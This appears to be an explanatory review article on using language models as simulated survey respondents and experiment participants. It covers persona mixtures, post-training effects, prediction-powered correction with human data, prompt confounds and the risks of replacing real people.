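The first stage was enough for a simpler task, in which GPT-4o chose whether to buy groceries at various prices. Initially, it often refused free products because it interpreted the zero price as an error. Once the prompt explained that the study varied prices on purpose, demand fell steadily as prices rose, as it does with people. In the harder experiments, GPT-5 and other reasoning models also often succeeded without the second stage.

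The second stage has a serious weakness as a way to predict behaviour, because telling a model to learn from the queue comes close to telling it the result of an experiment on whether people learn from queues. For a crowdfunding experiment, the prompt told the model to apply Bayes' rule explicitly, which few investors do. The model reproduced the human result, but this does not show that it reasoned as people do. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that in a new experiment the prompt cannot simply specify how participants reason, and they recommend basing the prompt on pilot studies or on the theory under test.

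### Agents that reason a limited number of steps

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, guarded against this problem by testing their prompts on games that the prompts were not written for. They started with the 11-20 game and wrote ten descriptions of players, most of which stated how many steps ahead the player thinks. GPT-4o reasoned in the role of each player and then chose a number. The researchers looked for the mixture of players that best matched the original students:

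minimise d(P, Σ w_θ P_θ), with every w_θ ≥ 0 and Σ w_θ = 1

P is the human distribution, P_θ is the distribution that description θ produces, w_θ is the share of the simulated population given that description, and d measures the distance between distributions. The best mixture consisted mainly of players who think one to three steps ahead (47%) and players who vary between zero and five steps (34%).

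This mixture matched the students far better than plain GPT-4o did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 2.7 to 0.3. It also fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28 on two variants of the game that were not used to choose the mixture.

The variants were needed because a good fit to one game proves little. Manning and Horton also built a mixture from ten prompts, each telling the model to always pick a particular number. It matched the original students' choices perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. A mixture of historical figures, 89% of it Julius Caesar, did not fit even the first game well.

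For a larger test, they defined 883,320 games with different ranges, payments and bonus rules, nearly all of them new. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as plain GPT-4o did. The agents also outperformed two predictions from economics, by a factor of 1.38 over the games' equilibrium solutions and 1.48 over a model of players with limited foresight. Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold for the whole collection.

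An advantage of 1.54 means that if plain GPT-4o gave a person's choice a probability of 10%, the agents typically gave it about 15%, which is a modest improvement. The test covered only people's first attempt at a game, so it does not show whether the agents would learn as people do. Both researchers have a financial interest in the company whose software ran the simulations.

The agents reasoned step by step before choosing, so reasoning in itself does not make a simulation less human. The prompts seem to have helped by limiting how far each agent reasoned and varying that limit between agents. Plain GPT-4o had no such limits, and chose 19 in 87% of its attempts at the original game.

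### Training models away from people and back

Prompts can only adjust what training has produced. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments, to measure the effect of training itself. The collection contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, for example, participants press one key for real words and another for invented ones such as "bunkpunk".

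A model reads the transcript and assigns a probability to each response the person gave. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(response)

Lower scores are better, and a model can score well only if the probabilities it assigns to people's errors match how often those errors occur. The measure therefore suits noisy behaviour, since a model that assigns nearly all its probability to the most common answer receives a large penalty whenever someone gives a different one.

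Across three families of open models, base models scored better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. On average, models trained to follow instructions scored 0.11 standard deviations worse than their base models, and models trained to reason scored 0.14 worse. These gaps are small but have grown. For instruction-following Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models improved.

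Post-trained models may match people less closely partly because they are more certain of their answers. But their most likely answer also matched people's less often than before, which greater certainty alone would not explain. The loss was greatest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

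The figure for reasoning models reflects their training rather than the act of reasoning, because the models assigned probabilities to the recorded responses without first writing a chain of thought. It therefore does not conflict with the experiments in which chain of thought helped. The results for lotteries are harder to reconcile. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models were better at predicting people's choices between lotteries, while Binz and colleagues found that they did worse in every domain, including risky choice. Many of the risky-choice experiments in Psych-201 let people learn from repeated outcomes, which may explain some of the difference.

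Adding personas with facts such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers did not repair the loss, changing the scores by only −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. The transcripts already contained the person's earlier responses in the session, so the personas may have provided little new information. The result fits the evidence from digital twins that a persona can make answers look distinctive without making them more accurate.

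Training a model further to predict people can also make it more human-like. Centaur, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, is a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur improved on the original model by 0.28 standard deviations on average, about twice the size of the loss from reasoning training.

An average improvement does not guarantee a good match on a particular task. When Gao and colleagues had an early release of Centaur play the 11-20 game, its requests varied, as people's do, but their distribution differed from that of the students' requests.

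## Correcting stand-ins with human data

Prompts and further training can make a model's answers more human-like, but neither guarantees that the model will match people's answers to a new question. Researchers can instead measure the model's error and correct for it. They ask a small number of real people the question, compare their answers with the model's answers for the same people, and use the difference to correct a much larger simulated sample.

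Suppose a city wants to know what share of residents support a congestion charge. A model simulates 10,000 residents, and 55% of them are in favour. The city also surveys 200 real residents. Of these, 43% are in favour, but the model predicted 52% for the same 200 people. Since the model overestimated their support by nine points, the city subtracts nine points from 55% to get a corrected estimate of 46%.

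### How the correction works

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate of the human average is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum is over the N simulated people, whose personas are X̃, and f is the model's answer. The second sum is over the n real people, who have personas X and gave answers Y.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the more common practice of checking a model on one task and then trusting it on a similar one. That practice is not safe even when the model is highly accurate, because the remaining errors may be related to whatever the researcher is studying. The paper cites a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When a regression used those labels, its 95% confidence intervals contained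 the true value only about 40% of the time.

The correction can work with an inaccurate model, but it has other requirements. The real and simulated people must come from the same population, or the researcher must know how to weight them. If the 200 residents are mostly cyclists, the nine-point error may not apply to drivers. The model must also not have trained on the 200 answers, because it would then make smaller errors on them than on other people's answers. The guarantee is approximate and concerns repeated large samples, so any single estimate can still be off.

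Real surveys often break the first requirement because some people don't respond. Doubly robust methods combine a model of who responds with a model of what people answer, and remain valid if either model is correct. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) tests such a method on existing datasets by hiding some human answers, so the true result is known.

All of these methods correct averages and other population figures. Lowering every digital twin's answer by nine points would not make any twin more like the person it represents, and when a patient cannot speak, there is no answer from the patient to compare with the stand-in's to measure its error.

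### How many extra people a model is worth

The simple formula trusts the model's answers fully when it moves from the 200 people to the whole city. Hullman and colleagues give a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = (human average) − λ × (model average for the n real people − model average for the N simulated people)

In the example this is 43 + 3λ, where 3 is the difference between the 55% support the model predicted in the city and the 52% it predicted among the people surveyed. This difference suggests that the survey happened to reach slightly too many opponents. A weight of λ = 1 gives the earlier answer of 46%. A weight of 0.2, suitable for a model that predicts individuals poorly, gives 43.6%.

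The variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to another, is

variance = Var(Y − λf) ÷ n + λ² Var(f) ÷ N

With unlimited simulated people the second term disappears. The best weight is then ρ × sd(Y) ÷ sd(f), where ρ is the correlation between the human and model answers, and the variance becomes

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y) ÷ n

Without the model, the variance of the estimate would be Var(Y) ÷ n, so n people with the model give the same precision as n ÷ (1 − ρ²) people without it. The table shows this effective sample size for 200 people, and its last column assumes that the model's answers vary as much as the human ones.

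| Correlation ρ | Best weight | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 500 |

With a weight of 1, a model with a correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than ignoring the model altogether.

The relevant correlation is between the model's predictions and people's answers, measured across people on the question being studied. A model that gets the average right but cannot tell people apart has a correlation of zero and adds nothing, because the researcher can only confirm the average by asking people. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that predicting individuals should not be the main test of synthetic data meant to describe populations. That is reasonable for an uncorrected silicon sample, but once human data are used to correct the estimate, how much the model helps depends on how well it predicts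 individuals' answers.

Current models' correlations are much closer to those at the top of the table than at the bottom. The twins in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of about 0.2, and Ahn and colleagues cite two other studies, one with a median of 0.028 and one with averages between 0.08 and 0.29. At a correlation of 0.29, 200 people would be as informative as 218. A correlation of 0.8 may not be possible on many questions. In Twin-2K-500, where 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations was stable, a model that predicted every stable difference perfectly would make 200 people as informative as about 515.

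Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, use this method to plan studies. The researcher calculates how many human and simulated participants to use from the budget and the cost of each kind of answer. In their test, 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective size of a human sample from 10,000 to at most 11,275. Krsteski and colleagues, in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), increased the effective size of a sample of 100 human answers by up to 14%. For estimates of an average, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human answers.

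Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends on prices. Suppose a real respondent costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. Simulating 10,000 people costs $100 and, at a correlation of 0.2, adds the equivalent of eight real respondents, who would cost $40 to recruit. At a correlation of 0.8, the same $100 would add the equivalent of about $1,700 worth of real respondents. Hullman and colleagues point out that a human sample large enough to measure the model's error reliably may already be large enough to answer the question.

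Krsteski and colleagues compared correction, better prompts and fine-tuning. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), their results show that the three complement one another. The formula explains why, since prompting and fine-tuning can raise the correlation, and correction then removes the remaining bias. But the same answers can't simply be used for both fine-tuning and correction. If a researcher used half of the 200 people for fine-tuning and the other half for correction, fine-tuning would have to raise the correlation from 0.2 to above 0.72 to match the precision of using all 200 for correction. Fine-tuning on answers from earlier surveys avoids this loss.

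*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) examines how to divide human answers among the questions in a survey. If all questions matter equally, the total variance is lowest when the number of people asked each question is proportional to the standard deviation of the part of their answers that the model fails to predict. A question for which this standard deviation is twice as large should therefore go to twice as many people.

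### When nobody has answered the question yet

Sometimes a researcher has human answers only to earlier, similar questions. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses those answers to decide how many simulated answers to trust on a new question. In one of its illustrations, the true share is 40% but the model's is 60%. With only a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. By about 18 answers, the interval no longer contains 40%, and further answers narrow it more around the wrong figure.

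For a yes-or-no question, the interval from k simulated answers is

ȳₖ ± z × sₖ × √(C ÷ k)

where ȳₖ is their average, sₖ their standard deviation, z the usual multiplier for the chosen confidence level, and C a factor above 1 that widens the interval to allow for the model's bias. The method forms such intervals for each earlier question and finds the largest k at which they still contain the human average nearly as often as they should. Dividing that k by C estimates how many real people the model is worth.

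Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, where it was about as informative as a random sample of 58 people. A sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. On the mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was about as informative as a sample of 20 pupils or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may score differently.

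A model alone can be as informative as 58 people yet add the equivalent of only eight to a sample of 200, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 58 depends on the new question resembling earlier ones, where the model's usual error is known. The prediction-powered correction doesn't assume this resemblance, so the error on the new question has to be estimated from the 200 people. The earlier questions could be a poor guide if the new one concerns an event after the model's training.

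### Prompts that change more than intended

In an experiment with people, random assignment keeps everything except the treatment the same on average. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show that this can fail with a language model, because the model fills in details the prompt leaves out, and those details can depend on the treatment.

Researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini with 40 supermarket products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the regular price. When a prompt stated a higher price, the model also gave higher estimates of what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how long the product would keep. Those estimates are sensible in ordinary life, where prices tend to rise together, but they defeat the purpose of an experiment meant to change one price and hold everything else constant.

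Gui and Toubia then compared simulated purchases with those of about 1,000 Americans. Demand among the real people fell as the price rose, but demand among the simulated customers first rose and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded. Adding demographic details to the personas helped but did not solve the problem. Stating the competitor's price holds it constant but also draws attention to a price that a real shopper might never have checked.

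Their remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the researcher varies the price independently of everything else. Researchers normally hide this from human participants to avoid influencing them. Revealing it improved the results of every model they tested, including reasoning models. It also improved results in the grocery experiment by Kong and colleagues.

When a model's error differs between conditions, human data can correct it only if they cover every condition. Suppose 60% of people would buy a product at $5 and 30% at $10, while the model predicts 70% and 65%. A firm that surveyed people only at $5 would subtract ten points from both predictions and expect 55% to buy at $10, which is 25 points too high. The correction would be accurate only at $5, where the firm already had data. Comparing two groups in an experiment usually cancels the errors they share, but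 this error would not cancel because it changes with the price.

### Trying prompts until a result appears

Researchers can also change a prompt until they get the result they hoped for, even without being dishonest. They will naturally look for a fault in the prompt when an answer seems implausible, and will probably stop looking when they get the answer they expected. Cummins tried 66 configurations, all defensible, which shows how much freedom researchers have to do this. Cummins wants researchers to agree on standards now, while the method is still new.

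The temptation is stronger in a political party. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulated focus groups until one supports its position. Factions can use human focus groups selectively too, but each one takes recruitment, a venue and an evening, so few factions could run many of them.

Correcting with human data considerably reduces this freedom. With the best weight, the model typically moves the estimate by about ρ times the standard error of the human average. In the congestion-charge example, this is 0.7 points when the correlation is 0.2, so changing the prompt could not turn 43% support into a majority. Without the correction, the estimate would move by the full difference between the prompts' results.

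Still, 0.7 points can push a borderline result over a significance threshold, and a researcher can also choose among outcomes and subgroups. If the researcher picks the prompt that best fits the same 200 answers used to correct the estimate, the model's error on those people will understate its error on others. The safest course is to choose the prompt with one group of people and correct the estimate with another, fix the model, settings and analysis before seeing the second group's answers, and report every configuration tried.

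### Where errors arise and what buyers should ask

A corrected average does not show which part of a simulation went wrong. Survey researchers have long used a framework called total survey error to trace errors to their sources. It separates errors of representation, such as leaving out people without a telephone, from errors of measurement, such as a misleading question. It also distinguishes bias, which pushes results in one direction, from variable error.

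Sen and colleagues (2026) have adapted the framework to simulations. Their version, total simulated survey error, attributes errors to the stages of a simulation's design. Suchecki and Florès report that in its test case, on voting in the 2024 American election, including attitudes such as party identification and ideology in the persona affected performance most strongly and consistently. A team whose simulated vote is wrong should therefore probably check what its personas contain before paying for a larger model. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also divides simulations into layers, and argues that a single overall score gives little idea of what to fix.

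Professional bodies have begun to issue guidance. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) also uses total survey error in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, which covers human oversight and what researchers should disclose. ESOMAR, an international association for market research, has published 20 questions for buyers of AI-based services. According to Voxco, a survey software company, the questions cover areas including the supplier's credentials, the purpose of the AI, transparency and human oversight. Toluna's *20 questions to help buyers of AI-based services* (2025) shows that suppliers answering them must also explain the role of AI in plain language and say what has worked less well.

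These questions are useful, but suppliers write their own answers and publish them partly as advertising. The list also covers AI services in general, so a buyer of simulated respondents needs more specific evidence. The most informative figure would be the correlation between simulated and real answers, measured across people, on questions like the buyer's own. The buyer should also ask how the error compares with that of a simple baseline and how many configurations the supplier tried before choosing the one it sells.

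### Exploring ideas and replacing people

Novelli and colleagues set out conditions for political parties that use simulated focus groups, and the purpose of the group comes first. A party that wants to observe how people work out what an issue means to them by talking to one another needs real people, however low the stakes. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and drop minority views, which are serious faults in a study of disagreement.

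If the party only wants to compare messages, whether it can rely on simulated voters depends on how much harm a wrong result could do and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters. Invented personas are acceptable for an internal brainstorm. Higher stakes require better data, and for the most serious decisions a simulation may help the party choose what to test but cannot replace the test. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that whether to enter an alliance, for example, is too risky a decision to base on simulated voters.

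These conditions are sensible but untested judgements. Their weakest part is the ranking of simulations by how much real data they use, which puts digital twins at the top. The twins in the 19 studies predicted individuals poorly despite their long records. A party would do better to rank its tools by how well they have predicted real voters on similar questions.

Simulations are easier to defend when used to prepare human research. Novelli and colleagues suggest using them to test a discussion guide or compare rules for moderators before taking up participants' time. Hullman and colleagues also suggest using them to find confusing instructions and choose among many possible experiments. An error at this stage usually does little harm, because researchers can catch it in the human study that follows.

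But simulations are a poor way to tell which effects are real. In the 154 simulated psychology experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the effects that people had shown, but it also produced about 72% of the effects that they had not. Suppose a psychologist has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work. At those rates, the simulations would support about 72 of the ideas, and only 8 of those would work. They would rule out fewer than a third of the bad ideas, along with two of the good ones.

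Ranking ideas by predicted effect is more promising, but small effects are hard to rank. In an earlier study by Manning and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, simulations got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller ones. Researchers should therefore also test a few low-ranked ideas on people, because otherwise they won't find out whether the ranking rejected good ones.

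The case against replacing people is strongest when the result will affect them. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) proposes a better way to generate survey answers, but warns that such answers can distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that an artificial opinion could become part of real politics if politicians, who help to set what the public thinks about, learn about public opinion from a model and repeat it to voters. Correcting the average would reduce that risk, but it would not let anyone raise a concern that the questionnaire left out.
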